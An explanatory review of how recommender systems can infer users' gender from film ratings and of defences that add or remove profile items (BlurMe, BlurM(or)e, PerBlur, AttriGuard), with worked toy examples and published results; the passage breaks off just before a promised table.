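# Dummy items and local differential privacy as defences against attribute inference in recommender systems: protection and cost in accuracy

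## What a list of ratings reveals, and to whom

A recommender system is software that ranks items for a user based on past choices by that user and others. Film services, shops and music platforms use such systems to decide what to show next, and to do so they record what each person watched, bought or rated. Choices differ on average by age, gender and city, so anyone who holds the record can often predict facts about a user that the user never stated. Researchers call such a prediction an attribute inference attack, and the predicted fact a private attribute.

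Two kinds of defence alter a user's record before it leaves the user, or before a service shares it. Profile perturbation does this mostly by adding dummy items, which the user never chose. Local differential privacy randomises the record under a mathematical limit on how much any one report can reveal. Both put false entries into the data the recommender uses, so both may make its recommendations worse.

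### How a recommender learns from the matrix

The record takes the form of a user–item matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. A cell holds a rating or, in many systems, only a mark that the user watched, clicked or bought the item. One user's row is that user's profile. Here is an invented matrix with four users and five films:

| | War film | Action film | Romance | Family film | Comedy |
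|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | – | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 2 | 3 | – | 3 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | – | 1 | 3 | – |

A common way to predict the missing ratings is matrix factorisation, which gives every user and every film a short list of numbers called an embedding. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the user's list and the film's list position by position and adds the results. Suppose Dev's embedding is (2, 0.5), the action film's is (2, 1) and the comedy's is (1, 1). The predicted rating is 2×2 + 0.5×1 = 4.5 for the action film and 2×1 + 0.5×1 = 2.5 for the comedy, so the system shows Dev the action film first.

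Training finds these numbers by starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them until the squared gaps between predicted and known ratings are small, with a penalty on large values so that the model does not fit noise. In the toy matrix, (2, 1) for Ana, (1, 2) for Ben and (1, 1) for Carla reproduce every known rating exactly if the war film has (2, 0), the romance (0, 2) and the family film (1, 2). The first number follows a taste for war and action, and the second a taste for romance and family films, although nobody entered a genre. Real data never fit so neatly and real embeddings are much longer, but this effect carries over to them.

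A new user who has not rated anything has no useful embedding, which is known as the cold-start problem. According to *How to Profile Privacy-Conscious Users in Recommender Systems* (2018), the usual remedy is to ask the user to rate well-chosen items or state attributes such as gender. Those answers also let the system's operator infer a good deal more about the user.

Researchers measure the quality of recommendations in two main ways. One is rating error, which compares predicted ratings with ratings that the researchers held back from training. The usual measure is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the mean squared error. A lower RMSE means more accurate predictions. If Dev later gives the action film 4 and the comedy 3, both predictions are off by half a point and the RMSE is 0.5.

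The other measure, NDCG@10, depends only on the order of the top ten recommendations, not the predicted values. A film that the user later chose scores 1/log₂(p + 1) points at position p, or 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. Dividing the total by the total for a perfect ordering gives a score from 0 to 1. A defence can leave the rating error almost unchanged and still push films the user would choose out of the top ten, so its effect on one measure cannot be inferred from its effect on the other.

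### The attack, step by step

An attacker first needs training data from users whose attribute is known. Such users are easy to find, because many people disclose the attribute themselves. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) studies the users who don't. It cites studies of Facebook in which almost 30% of users did not disclose their age, 20% withheld their gender and more than 95% withheld their political affiliation.

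Next the attacker trains a classifier on the profiles of the users who disclosed their gender. Logistic regression, the most common choice in this literature, learns one weight per film, and a positive weight points towards "male". In the toy example, the invented weights are +1.2 for the war film, +0.8 for the action film, −0.9 for the romance, −0.6 for the family film and +0.1 for the comedy.

The attacker then applies the classifier to a user who has not disclosed their gender, only that they rated the war film, the action film and the comedy. This user scores 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.1, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 89% that the user is a man.

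Researchers test attribute inference on users whose attribute they already know. They typically use ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the users into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

### Gender from film ratings: BlurMe and its replications

*BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) set the pattern for later studies. It showed that a recommender could infer gender from ratings alone, and proposed a defence that adds ratings to the profile. One of its data sets was MovieLens-1M, published by the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota and also used in most later work. It holds about a million ratings of some 3,700 films by 6,040 users, each of whom rated at least 20 films and stated a gender, recorded only as male or female.

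*BlUrM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019) reprints the original MovieLens results beside its own reproduction. In the original 2012 study, logistic regression correctly inferred the gender of 80.2% of users. The study also reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen man a more "male" score than a randomly chosen woman; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression reached 0.85, and a support vector machine, which separates two groups by the widest possible gap, reached 0.86. Two versions of naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats each film as separate evidence, reached 0.84 and 0.81.

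The naive Bayes version that scored 0.81 used only which films each user had rated, not the rating values, and lost little by it. Strucks (2019) tested this directly in his master's thesis, *Protecting Implicit Sensitive Information from Inference Attacks*, by replacing every rating in the matrix with a 1. Logistic regression scored an AUC of 0.81 both before and after the change. On this data set, then, the evidence of a user's gender is almost entirely in which films they rated. Replacing the five-point scale with a "watched" mark would not protect users from this inference, so a defence has to change which films appear in the profile.

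Strucks also measured how much of a profile the attack needs by keeping only a random selection of each user's ratings. With one film per user, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. It rose to 0.69 with at most 20 films and 0.78 with at most 100, but hardly improved beyond 200. He also found 76 films, about 2% of the catalogue, that men and women treated significantly differently. Those films alone gave an AUC of 0.80, though this may be slightly too high because the thesis describes choosing them on the whole data set, including test users. With the 76 removed, the remaining films still gave 0.79, so hiding a few of the most revealing films would give almost no protection.

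The exact scores depend on details that papers do not always include. Strucks and colleagues reached 76% accuracy in their reproduction, compared with 80.2% in the original. Rescaling the ratings to lie between 0 and 1 raised their result to 81%. They also cite a 2019 deep-learning attack that reached 82%, so a more elaborate classifier had not improved accuracy much by then.

### A recent measurement

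Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, asked whether common beliefs about what men and women watch help an attacker infer a user's gender. Between November 2023 and March 2024 they surveyed 630 people, 401 men and 229 women, on how much they liked each of 21 genres. Liking action, adventure, comedy, crime, horror or war films was associated with being male, and liking animation, drama, family films or romance with being female. With the other genres held constant, the odds that a respondent was a man were 5.4 times as high among people who liked action films a lot as among people who did not like them at all.

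Roy and colleagues then counted how often "male" and "female" genres occurred among the films each MovieLens user had rated, and gave the classifier these two counts along with the ratings. On a single split, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 79.5% to 82.7%. Under ten-fold cross-validation the gain was only about one point, from 80% to 81%, and results varied by one to two points between folds. The counts add little on this data set, probably because the average profile has 166 films and already contains the information the genres would add. The gain was clearer on a data set from Yahoo's film service, where users had rated about 27 films each and accuracy rose from 75% to 78%.

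The ratings alone give about the same accuracy in this study as in 2012, which is unsurprising because the data set is the same and its users rated their films around 2000. The newer work adds evidence that people surveyed in 2023 and 2024 still differ by gender in the genres they like, though the sample was recruited through social media and nearly half were students.

### Why 80% is less than it sounds

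Of the 6,040 MovieLens users, 4,331 are men, so a program that ignores the profiles and always answers "male" is right for 71.7% of users. The attacker's gain from the profiles is the accuracy above this base rate, which is 8.5 points for BlurMe's 80.2%.

Accuracy alone also hides how well an attack works on the smaller group. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of men and the share of women whom the attacker classifies correctly. Always answering "male" scores 100% on men and 0% on women, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Roy and colleagues report both shares for classifiers given only the ratings, and the last column below shows their average. AdaBoost and XGBoost both combine many small decision trees.

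| Attacker on MovieLens-1M | Accuracy | Men right | Women right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "male" | 71.7% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| AdaBoost | 69.7% | 68.9% | 71.5% | 70.2% |
| XGBoost | 77.6% | 84.3% | 60.3% | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.5% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 80.1% |
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 79.6% | 81.0% | 80.3% |

AdaBoost correctly identifies about seven in ten men and seven in ten women, which is a substantial leak, even though it is less accurate overall than a program that always answers "male". XGBoost's accuracy is eight points higher than AdaBoost's, but most of that difference comes from predicting "male" more often, and its balanced accuracy is only two points higher. Accuracy can be just as misleading when judging a defence. If a defence lowers the attacker's accuracy from 80% to 70%, it may have removed the leak altogether, or the attacker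 may still perform as well as AdaBoost.

Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker when compared with the base rate. Roy and colleagues report that 74.5% of MovieLens users fit the stereotypes, meaning that their profiles contain at least as many genres associated with their own gender as with the other, and they read this as strong alignment. But guessing gender by counting genres would be less than three percentage points more accurate than always guessing "male".

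An attack that works across a population can still be wrong about a particular person. In the ten-fold test, logistic regression on ratings alone had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.75. The paper defines men as the positive class, but with 72% men and 80% accuracy, these figures are arithmetically possible only if women are the positive class. The attack therefore found three quarters of the women, and about four in ten of the users it labelled as women were men. An advertiser can tolerate that error rate, but a mislabelled user suffers a different kind of harm, which accuracy figures don't measure.

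### Four attackers

Who can run the attack depends on what they can see.

**The service that receives the profile** is in the strongest position to infer a user's attribute. It holds every user's ratings, and the attribute of each user who disclosed it. It also has a commercial motive. *Method and Apparatus for Inferring User Demographics* (2015), a European patent application with a priority date of June 2012, describes inferring a new user's demographics from ratings in order to recommend items or target advertisements. The service can also choose which items it asks users to rate. Bhagat and colleagues built an attack into matrix factorisation by adding, for each film, a term for how far men's and women's ratings of it shift. The system then asks new users to rate whichever film is expected to reduce its uncertainty about their gender the most, while appearing only to learn their taste.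 After ten questions, this attack was 3 to 20% more accurate than other methods, depending on the data set, and did not make the recommendations worse. The researchers simulated it on stored ratings, so whether real users would notice the odd choice of films remains untested.

**Someone who obtains the whole matrix** sees the same profiles without running the service. Services publish data for research, as Netflix did in 2006 for a public contest, and Strucks lists contractors, insiders and breaches as other routes. Removing names does not prevent the attack, which never uses them. This attacker must find labelled users, and Roy and colleagues list advertisers, banks, insurers and criminals among those with a reason to look for them.

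**Someone who reads the embeddings** sees only the short lists of numbers that the recommender computed, not the ratings. In the toy matrix, those numbers would be enough to separate Ana and Dev, whose first number is larger, from Ben, whose second number is larger. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training* argues that user representations can reveal private information to someone without access to the training data. *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues, 2024) also treats a model's internal representations as a separate route for leaks. A company that gives a partner embeddings instead of raw histories has therefore not made the data anonymous.

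**Someone who sees only the recommendations**, by intercepting them or looking at a shared screen, has the least information about the user. But recommendations that reflect a user's taste also reflect any attributes that correlate with it.

A defence applied before upload can affect all four, because the matrix, the embeddings and the recommendations all derive from the profile that the user sends. The service and anyone who obtains the matrix see the altered profile itself. The other two see the results of training, which fits patterns shared across many users and may smooth away a few false entries, so protection measured on profiles does not necessarily carry over to embeddings or recommendations. If the service itself alters the data just before publishing it, the defence hinders only the outsider who obtains the published matrix, since the service keeps the originals and computes embeddings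 and recommendations from them. No change to the profile can withdraw ratings that the user uploaded earlier or erase an attribute that the service learned in some other way.

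## Adding dummy items to a profile

Four methods published between 2012 and 2024 change which films appear in a profile, and they follow similar steps in much the same order. The defender scores every item by how strongly it indicates each value of the private attribute, decides how many dummy items to add, chooses them, gives them ratings, and decides whether to remove some real items. In the experiments on all four methods, the private attribute is gender.

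### The steps on one small profile

In this example, the invented user from the earlier example, who rated the war film, the action film and the comedy, is a man who wants to hide his gender. The defender gets the item scores just as an attacker would, from the weights of a trained classifier. In the toy classifier, the scores of his three films add up to 2.1. The two films he has not rated, the romance (−0.9) and the family film (−0.6), both point towards "female", so they are the candidates for dummy items.

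| Films in the profile | Total score | Probability of "male" |
|---|---|---|
| War, action, comedy | 2.1 | 89% |
| The same plus the romance | 1.2 | 77% |
| The same plus the romance and the family film | 0.6 | 65% |
| Both dummy films added, action film (+0.8) removed | −0.2 | 45% |
| Both dummy films added, war film (+1.2) removed | −0.6 | 35% |

Adding two dummy films to a profile of three is a lot compared with published experiments, which mostly add between 1% and 10% of the profile's length. For the average MovieLens user, that is about 2 to 17 films.

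If the defender could add only one film, the romance would shift the classifier's output more. But if this user's embedding is (2, 0.5), like Dev's, the recommender predicts that he would rate the romance 1 and the family film 3, so adding the family film would misrepresent his taste less. Much of the later work tries to avoid this conflict between hiding the attribute and preserving the user's taste.

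The dummy films also need ratings, unless the system records only which films a user watched. One option is the film's average rating, rounded to a whole number, which in the toy matrix is 2 for the romance and 4 for the family film. The other is the rating the recommender predicts for this user, which is 1 for the romance and 3 for the family film.

After both additions, the classifier still rates "male" as more likely. Removing the action film as well brings the probability of "male" close to 50%, while removing the war film instead brings it well below 50%. Going further below 50% does not give more privacy. If a defence makes most men look like women and most women look like men, an attacker who knows this can reverse every prediction.

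### BlurMe

Weinsberg and colleagues built their 2012 defence, BlurMe, on this procedure. They trained a logistic regression and used its weights to rank films in two lists, one for films that indicate women and one for films that indicate men. BlurMe extends each man's profile from the women's list and each woman's profile from the men's list. The researchers compared three ways of choosing from a list. The random strategy gives every film on it the same chance, the sampled strategy favours films with larger weights, and the greedy strategy takes films from the top. Strucks and colleagues reprint the results on MovieLens-1M:

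| Attacker's accuracy | No change | 1% added | 5% added | 10% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.2% | 77.6% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Sampled | 80.2% | 75.2% | 58.6% | 35.5% |
| Greedy | 80.2% | 57.7% | 17.3% | 2.5% |

The researchers trained the attacker's classifier on unaltered profiles and altered the profiles of only a tenth of the users at a time. Under these conditions, the choice of dummy films mattered more than their number. Adding 1% more films chosen greedily, or about two for an average profile, lowered the classifier's accuracy more than adding 10% chosen at random.

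The BlurMe paper treats the classifier's 2.5% accuracy as a success, but Strucks and colleagues disagree. An attacker who reverses the classifier's predictions would be right for 97.5% of users, far more often than without a defence. Slokom, Hanjalic and Larson (2021), in *Towards user-oriented privacy for recommender system data*, therefore aim for an AUC of 0.5, where reversing the predictions gains nothing. By that standard, 10% greedy additions are much too many.

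The size of the effect can also depend on whether the attacker rescales the ratings. In the 2019 reproduction, 10% greedy additions lowered the classifier's accuracy from 76% to 2%. When Strucks and colleagues rescaled the ratings to lie between 0 and 1, the same additions lowered it only from 81% to 70%. They did not explain the difference. One possible cause is that training penalises large weights, and smaller inputs make this penalty stronger. The classifier would then rely on more films, so a few dummy films would count for less. But rescaling does not always weaken the defence. Slokom and colleagues also rescaled the ratings and tuned the classifier's settings, and 10% greedy additions still cut the AUC from 0.87 to 0.22. A defender should therefore test against several versions of a classifier before relying on any one figure.

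Weinsberg and colleagues report that dummy items had an insignificant effect on recommendations, and that average and predicted ratings worked almost equally well. In the reproduction, the RMSE of matrix factorisation improved from 0.877 to 0.839 with 10% greedy additions. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because a dummy rating equal to the film's average is easy to predict, so the error falls if some dummy ratings end up among the test ratings.

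Slokom and colleagues kept dummy items out of the test data and found a smaller gain in accuracy. With 5% dummy items added, the mean absolute error, which averages the gaps between predicted and actual ratings without squaring them, fell from 0.753 to 0.748. They also trained a recommender to rank films rather than predict ratings, and BlurMe made its rankings worse, lowering NDCG@10 by 6%, from 0.163 to 0.154.

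### BlurM(or)e and the problem of visible additions

Greedy selection adds the same few films to nearly every man's profile, so the number of ratings for those films rises sharply. In the MovieLens data altered by BlurMe, the film *Persuasion* had about ten times its original number of ratings. Strucks and colleagues point out that such spikes are visible in a simple bar chart of ratings per film. An attacker could compare the counts with each film's popularity elsewhere, conclude that someone had altered the data, and then reverse the classifier's predictions or delete the suspicious films. The researchers did not test the attack under realistic conditions, because they had the original data for comparison and a real attacker would not.

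BlurM(or)e, a repair of BlurMe, adds films from the same greedy lists in order but stops using a film once its number of ratings has doubled. It then removes about as many ratings as it added, at random, from users with at least 200 films, since the attacker learns little from a profile beyond that length. With a 10% addition, the data set grew only from 1,000,209 ratings to 1,000,395, compared with 1,099,545 under BlurMe. Seven films lost all their ratings and dropped out of the catalogue.

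The cap removes the spikes, but altered profiles still look unnatural in other ways. In his thesis, Strucks trained a second classifier to tell altered profiles from real ones, and it recognised BlurM(or)e's profiles almost as easily as BlurMe's. He then proposed a variant, BlurMeBetter, which alters only the profiles of users whose gender the first classifier predicts correctly and with high confidence. At its strictest setting, it left 2,756 of the 6,040 profiles unchanged. The table compares the methods on MovieLens-1M with 10% greedy additions.

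| Method | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy at spotting altered profiles | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 76% | 68% | 0.877 |
| BlurMe | 2% | 99% | 0.839 |
| BlurM(or)e | 19% | 98% | 0.847 |
| BlurMeBetter | 19% | 79% | 0.852 |

The 68% for unaltered data is a baseline, which Strucks obtained by using the classifier to tell the first half of the real users from the second half. It is above 50%, probably because the two halves joined the service at different times. The films that most strongly indicated a user was in the first half included *Almost Famous* and *Meet the Parents*, both released in late 2000.

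BlurMeBetter comes closest to that baseline, with a gap of 11 points. Strucks considers this gap too small for an attacker to be sure that the data are altered. If the attacker does find out, however, an accuracy of 19% is a poor result for the defender, because reversing the answers would make them right 81% of the time. Adding 5% instead seems the better setting. It left the attacker at 47%, with 78% accuracy at spotting altered profiles.

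These percentages do not apply to other kinds of data. Strucks also tested the methods on data from 400 users of a Czech dating site, where the attacker's AUC was 0.99 before any change, probably because men mostly rate women's profiles and women mostly rate men's. With 10% added, the AUC was still 0.65 under BlurM(or)e and 0.76 under BlurMeBetter. A defender has to find the right amount for each data set by running the attack.

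### PerBlur: dummy items that suit the user

PerBlur ("personalised blurring") takes into account whether a user would plausibly have watched the films it adds, unlike BlurMe and BlurM(or)e. *Towards Purpose-Aware Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Predictive Applications* (Slokom, 2024) presents it as an example of a defence designed for the data's intended use, in contrast to generic noise.

PerBlur starts from the same two lists of indicative films but cuts each to its top 50. For each user, it then finds other users with similar ratings and counts how many of them have rated each film. A high count means this user is likely to have rated the film too, though not necessarily to have liked it. PerBlur adds the films with the highest counts from the opposite gender's list and gives each the rating it predicts for this user. Like BlurM(or)e, it stops adding a film once its number of ratings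 has doubled.

Cutting the list to 50 films is essential. When Slokom and colleagues let PerBlur choose from the whole list, the attacker inferred gender as well as it did from unaltered data. Adding films that suit a user but are only weakly associated with gender offers no protection.

A second version also removes films from each user's profile, starting with those most typical of the user's own gender, until the total number of removals matches the number of additions. The additions grow with the length of the profile, but every user above a minimum of 20 films loses about the same number, roughly three with 2% added on MovieLens-1M. A user with 50 films gains one dummy and loses three real entries, while a user with 500 gains ten and also loses three, so people with short profiles lose a larger share of their real entries.

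Slokom and colleagues tested PerBlur on MovieLens-1M, on 2,372 users of the film site Flixster, and on 884 users of the music service Last.fm, with artists as the items. They altered every user's profile, not a tenth at a time, and trained the attackers on unaltered data. The results on MovieLens-1M were:

| Method | Share added | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, support vector machine | Change in NDCG@10 |
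|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0.87 | 0.82 | – |
| BlurMe | 5% | 0.48 | 0.42 | −6.0% |
| PerBlur | 5% | 0.59 | 0.52 | +0.2% |
| PerBlur with removal | 2% | 0.53 | 0.46 | −6.0% |

The table supports a more modest claim than the researchers' conclusion that PerBlur can defeat the classifier with little or no loss of accuracy. PerBlur without removal preserved the accuracy of the recommendations, but logistic regression still did better than chance. The two methods that brought its AUC within 0.03 of chance each lowered NDCG@10 by about 6%. PerBlur with 10% added brought the AUC below chance, to 0.43, but the paper does not report NDCG@10 at that level. The loss of accuracy from a full defence by PerBlur without removal is therefore unknown for this data set.

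On Flixster, PerBlur needed 10% additions to lower the AUC from 0.87 to 0.57, and NDCG@10 fell by 3.5%. On Last.fm, 5% additions lowered the AUC from 0.77 to 0.49, and NDCG@10 fell by 4%, which is within the variation between repeated tests. Predicted ratings gave better rankings than average ratings on both film data sets. With average ratings, PerBlur reduced NDCG@10 on MovieLens-1M by 1.9%. The BlurMe experiments had found almost no difference between the two kinds of rating, but they measured rating error rather than ranking.

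### Who pays, and how stereotyped the results are

An average loss can hide a larger loss for one group. On MovieLens-1M, women received worse recommendations than men even before any change, with an NDCG@10 of 0.148 against 0.170. BlurMe lowered this score by 9.5% for women and 4.8% for men. With PerBlur, women lost 2.9% and men gained 1.2%. Both groups did better than under BlurMe, but the gap between them widened by about as much. On Flixster, where men were the minority, men lost 8.7% and women 4.9% with BlurMe, and men lost 4.0% and women 3.3% with PerBlur. The smaller group lost more in both film data sets. Slokom and colleagues describe this uneven loss as a new finding and advise checking for it before using any such defence.

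They also examined whether PerBlur makes recommendations less stereotyped. They measured the share of correct recommendations that belong to the 10, 20 or 50 films most typical of the user's own gender. On MovieLens-1M, PerBlur without removal changed this share little. With removal, the share for the 50 most typical films fell from 0.82% to 0.51% for women and from 1.28% to 0.73% for men.

The researchers count this as a gain in diversity, assuming that users would welcome less stereotyped suggestions. But a recommendation counts as correct only if the user later chose the film. The lower share therefore means that the recommender missed some films these users wanted, which accounts for part of the 6% loss in NDCG@10. Stored data cannot show whether users would have been happier with the films recommended instead.

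### Altering only stereotypical users

Escobedo and colleagues took up the idea of sparing some users in 2024. Their method, stereotypicality-based obfuscation, scores items with a simple formula instead of a classifier's weights. If *m* is the share of men who watched a film and *w* the share of women, the film's score for a male user is

(m − w) / max(m, w).

The score runs from −1 to 1, and its sign is reversed for a female user. A film that 40% of men and 10% of women watched scores (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.75 for a man.

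A user's own score is the mean or median over the films in the profile. The method changes only the profiles of users whose score is at least the average for all users. For each of these users, it selects candidate films, up to 10% of the profile's length. Candidates for addition are the most counter-stereotypical films the user has not watched, and candidates for removal are the most stereotypical films in the profile. The method then adds or removes each candidate with a probability equal to the size of its score, so a film with a score of 0.75 has a 75% chance of being changed. Because the draw is random, two similar users do not receive identical changes.

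The researchers tested additions, removals and an even mix of both. They used MovieLens-1M and a Last.fm data set of 9,364 users, 81% of them men, and recorded only whether a user had interacted with an item. Their attacker was a small neural network trained on profiles that the defence had already altered. These are the MovieLens-1M results for a matrix factorisation recommender:

| Change to profiles | Attacker's balanced accuracy | NDCG@10 |
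|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 0.345 |
| Remove stereotypical films | 56.6% | 0.340 |
| Add counter-stereotypical films | 83.3% | 0.287 |
| Half removals, half additions | 72.6% | 0.311 |
| Add random films | 59.7% | 0.339 |
| PerBlur, additions only | 61.6% | 0.334 |

Removal worked best, cutting the attacker's lead over guessing from 11.8 points to 6.6 while lowering NDCG@10 by 1.3%. In two other recommenders, one based on a graph of users and items and one on a neural network, NDCG@10 fell by 1.3% and 1.8%. On Last.fm, removal lowered the attacker's balanced accuracy from 55.0% to 51.4%, though the attacker had little success there to begin with.

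Adding counter-stereotypical films made the leak much worse and damaged the recommendations too. Escobedo and colleagues suggest that the large pool of possible additions may be the cause. A more specific possible explanation is that the formula depends on the ratio between the two shares, regardless of how many people watched the film. In MovieLens-1M, a film that ten women and one man had watched would score −0.96 for a man. The most extreme scores therefore tend to belong to obscure films. When the method adds such films to the profiles of many men, an attacker who trains on altered data can learn that they mark altered male profiles. Random additions leave no such mark, which would explain why they did better.

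The favourable result for removal also needs a caveat, because the defence might not work against a stronger attacker. The neural network reached a balanced accuracy of only 61.8% on unaltered MovieLens profiles, whereas the logistic regression in the 2025 study by Roy and colleagues reached about 80% on the same data set.

### Using such a defence in practice

All of these methods require the user's true gender, because it determines the direction of the change. Users can enter their gender in a program on their own device, but a service that alters its matrix before sharing it knows the gender only of users who disclosed it. The service could infer the rest, but every wrong guess would help the attacker. If a woman's profile looked male, the service would add "female" films to it, which would move the attacker's classifier towards the right answer. Asking everyone for their gender would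 avoid these errors but create a new sensitive record.

A program on the user's device, by contrast, has the user's attribute but lacks other users' data. To run BlurMe, it needs only the two ranked lists, which anyone with enough labelled profiles could publish. For the stereotypicality method, it needs the shares of men and women who watched each item and the average user score, which could also be published. BlurM(or)e and PerBlur are easier for the service to run, because BlurM(or)e requires a running count of each film's ratings across all users and PerBlur requires the profiles of similar users.

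The kind of record also limits what a user can add or remove. Users can withhold a rating or rate a film they have never seen, but they cannot hide a film from the company that streamed it or a purchase from the shop that delivered it, and a dummy purchase costs money. Removing items from these records is therefore an option only when the company prepares the data for someone else.

Users also have to accept what the defence puts in their history. Slokom and colleagues argue that a defence should be understandable and unobtrusive, and give the example of adding *Gone with the Wind* to a man's profile. He can easily see why it would blur his gender, but he may not want a film with a racist depiction of the American South there. PerBlur adds films that people with similar taste have rated, which makes an objectionable film less likely but does not rule it out. The researchers tested the method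 only on stored data, without asking users.

Users may also find the additions harder to understand than that example suggests. Strucks lists the films that logistic regression most strongly associated with men, and the first two are *Grand Hotel*, a 1932 drama, and *Simply Irresistible*, a romantic comedy. Few women would guess why a program had added these films to their profile.

Adding a film as a dummy item also keeps it from being recommended, because a recommender normally leaves out items that the user has already rated. This matters most for PerBlur, which adds films that the user is likely to choose. The published accuracy figures do not include this loss, because Slokom and colleagues never used a film from a user's test set as a dummy item for that user. A program on the user's device could store the real history separately and hide the dummy films on screen, but the service would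 still treat them as watched.

Zhang, Gao and Chen (2020), in *A Practical Defense against Attribute Inference Attacks in Session-based Recommendations*, use dummy identities instead of adding false items to a profile. Their system, BiasBooster, runs on the user's side. It divides a person's clicks, searches and ratings into weakly related segments, carries out each segment under a different dummy identity, and merges the resulting recommendations into one list. They built a Chrome extension to show that this is feasible, and report a substantial drop in the attacker's average accuracy on two data sets with a minor loss in recommendation quality. Splitting a history shortens each profile, which should make inference harder, but even short profiles leak private information. The service might also link the identities through a shared payment card, device or network address, which would undermine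 the protection.

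## Finding the smallest change that misleads a classifier

BlurMe and its successors need a user's true gender to decide which films to add. *AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) presents a defence that does not need the true value. The defender trains its own classifier on users who disclose the attribute. For each possible value, a program then finds the smallest set of profile entries it must change to make the classifier output that value, and it applies one of these sets of changes at random. The users being protected never enter the attribute, so the defender has no list of their true values that someone could steal.

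The method borrows from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Researchers mostly treat such alterations as attacks, for instance on malware detectors. Here the classifier belongs to the person intruding on the user's privacy, so misleading it protects the user.

### Why the optimal defence is out of reach

In theory, a defender could calculate the best defence against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. For every pair of true and altered profiles, the defender would set the probability of turning the first into the second. The attacker knows these probabilities and how often each attribute value occurs with each profile in the population, so they can work out from an altered profile how likely each value is and guess the most likely one. The defender would choose the probabilities that make this guess correct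 least often, while keeping the expected number of changes within a limit.

This defence is game-theoretic, and its protection does not depend on which classifier the attacker uses. Earlier researchers solved the problem for hiding a person's location, where the data consist of a single entry, but profiles have far more entries. With five films and only "watched" marks, there are 32 possible profiles and 32 × 32 = 1,024 probabilities to choose, which is easy. With 100 items that a user can rate from 1 to 5 or leave unrated, there are 6¹⁰⁰ profiles and 6²⁰⁰ probabilities, a number with 156 digits. Real catalogues have far more than 100 items.

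AttriGuard avoids this calculation by handling one user's profile at a time. It groups all possible changes to the profile by what the defender's classifier would output after each change, and keeps only the smallest change it can find in each group. If the attribute is one of 25 cities, AttriGuard has only 25 probabilities to choose. But the defender gives up the guarantee, and the protection now depends on the attacker's classifier reacting to the changes much as the defender's does.

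### Phase I: the fewest changes for each value

Let x be the user's profile, with every entry scaled to lie between 0 (not rated) and 1 (five stars), and let C be the defender's classifier. For each attribute value i, Phase I looks for the change

r_i = the r with the smallest ‖r‖₀ such that C(x + r) = i,

where ‖r‖₀ is the number of entries that r alters. For the value that the classifier already outputs, r_i is zero.

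The search is greedy. At each step, the program estimates how much it could raise the classifier's confidence in value i by increasing or decreasing each entry. It does this by multiplying the slope of the confidence with respect to that entry by how far the entry can still move. The program makes the change with the highest estimate, checks the classifier's output, and repeats until the output is i. Users can choose between three policies, which let the program change existing ratings, add new ones, or do both.

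The invented man from the earlier examples watched the war film, the action film and the comedy, and the toy classifier gives him a score of 2.1, which means "male". If he allows both kinds of change, the search for "female" runs as follows:

| Step | Change | Effect on the score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the war film | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Add the romance | −0.9 | 0.0 (undecided) |
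| 3 | Remove the action film | −0.8 | −0.8 ("female") |

Neither of the stricter policies would work for him. Adding both films he has not watched leaves the score at 0.6, and removing all three he has watched leaves it at 0. In such cases AttriGuard automatically switches to the policy that allows both additions and removals, so a user who agreed only to additions may still lose real entries.

For a linear classifier and an attribute with two values, the greedy search finds the smallest change, because each entry affects the score independently. With more values or a neural network, it may miss a smaller change. Jia and Gong therefore compared it with three existing methods for building adversarial examples. The most elaborate took more than two hours per user with logistic regression as the defender's classifier, and about twelve days with a neural network. It also failed to produce about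 a quarter of the changes, partly because its results had to be rounded to whole stars. The greedy search always succeeded, and took 9 seconds with logistic regression and about four and a half minutes with the neural network.

In these experiments, the program moved an entry by the full length of the scale at each step, so every change either gave an app five stars or deleted its rating. This keeps the number of changes low, but a five-star rating for an unwanted app probably misleads a recommender more than the predicted ratings that PerBlur uses.

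### Phase II: drawing one change at random

Always applying the change for a different value would repeat BlurMe's mistake, because an attacker could learn to reverse the classifier's answers. AttriGuard instead draws value i with probability M_i and applies r_i. The defender sets a target distribution p, such as equal probabilities for all values, and the user sets a limit β on the expected number of changed entries. The program then solves this problem:

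minimise Σ p_i log(p_i / M_i)

subject to Σ M_i ‖r_i‖₀ ≤ β, Σ M_i = 1 and every M_i > 0.

The quantity to be minimised is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when M equals p and grows as the two distributions move apart. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. Its solution is

M_i = p_i / (μ₀‖r_i‖₀ + λ),

where μ₀ and λ are two numbers that enforce the limit and make the probabilities add up to 1. The more entries a value requires the program to change, the further its probability falls relative to the target.

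Suppose an attribute has two values. Keeping the classifier's current guess requires no changes, and switching it to the other value requires four. The target is 50/50 and the limit is one expected change. Switching with probability M₂ requires 4 × M₂ changes on average, so M₂ can be at most 0.25. The formula gives the same answer with λ = 2/3 and μ₀ = 1/3. The current guess has probability 0.5 / (2/3) = 0.75, and the other value has probability 0.5 / (4/3 + 2/3) = 0.25. With a limit of two expected changes, the probability of a switch reaches the target of 0.5, and a higher limit makes no further difference.

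The last column below shows how this would affect an attacker who was right about 80% of users, if every user needed four changes and the attacker's classifier always agreed with the defender's.

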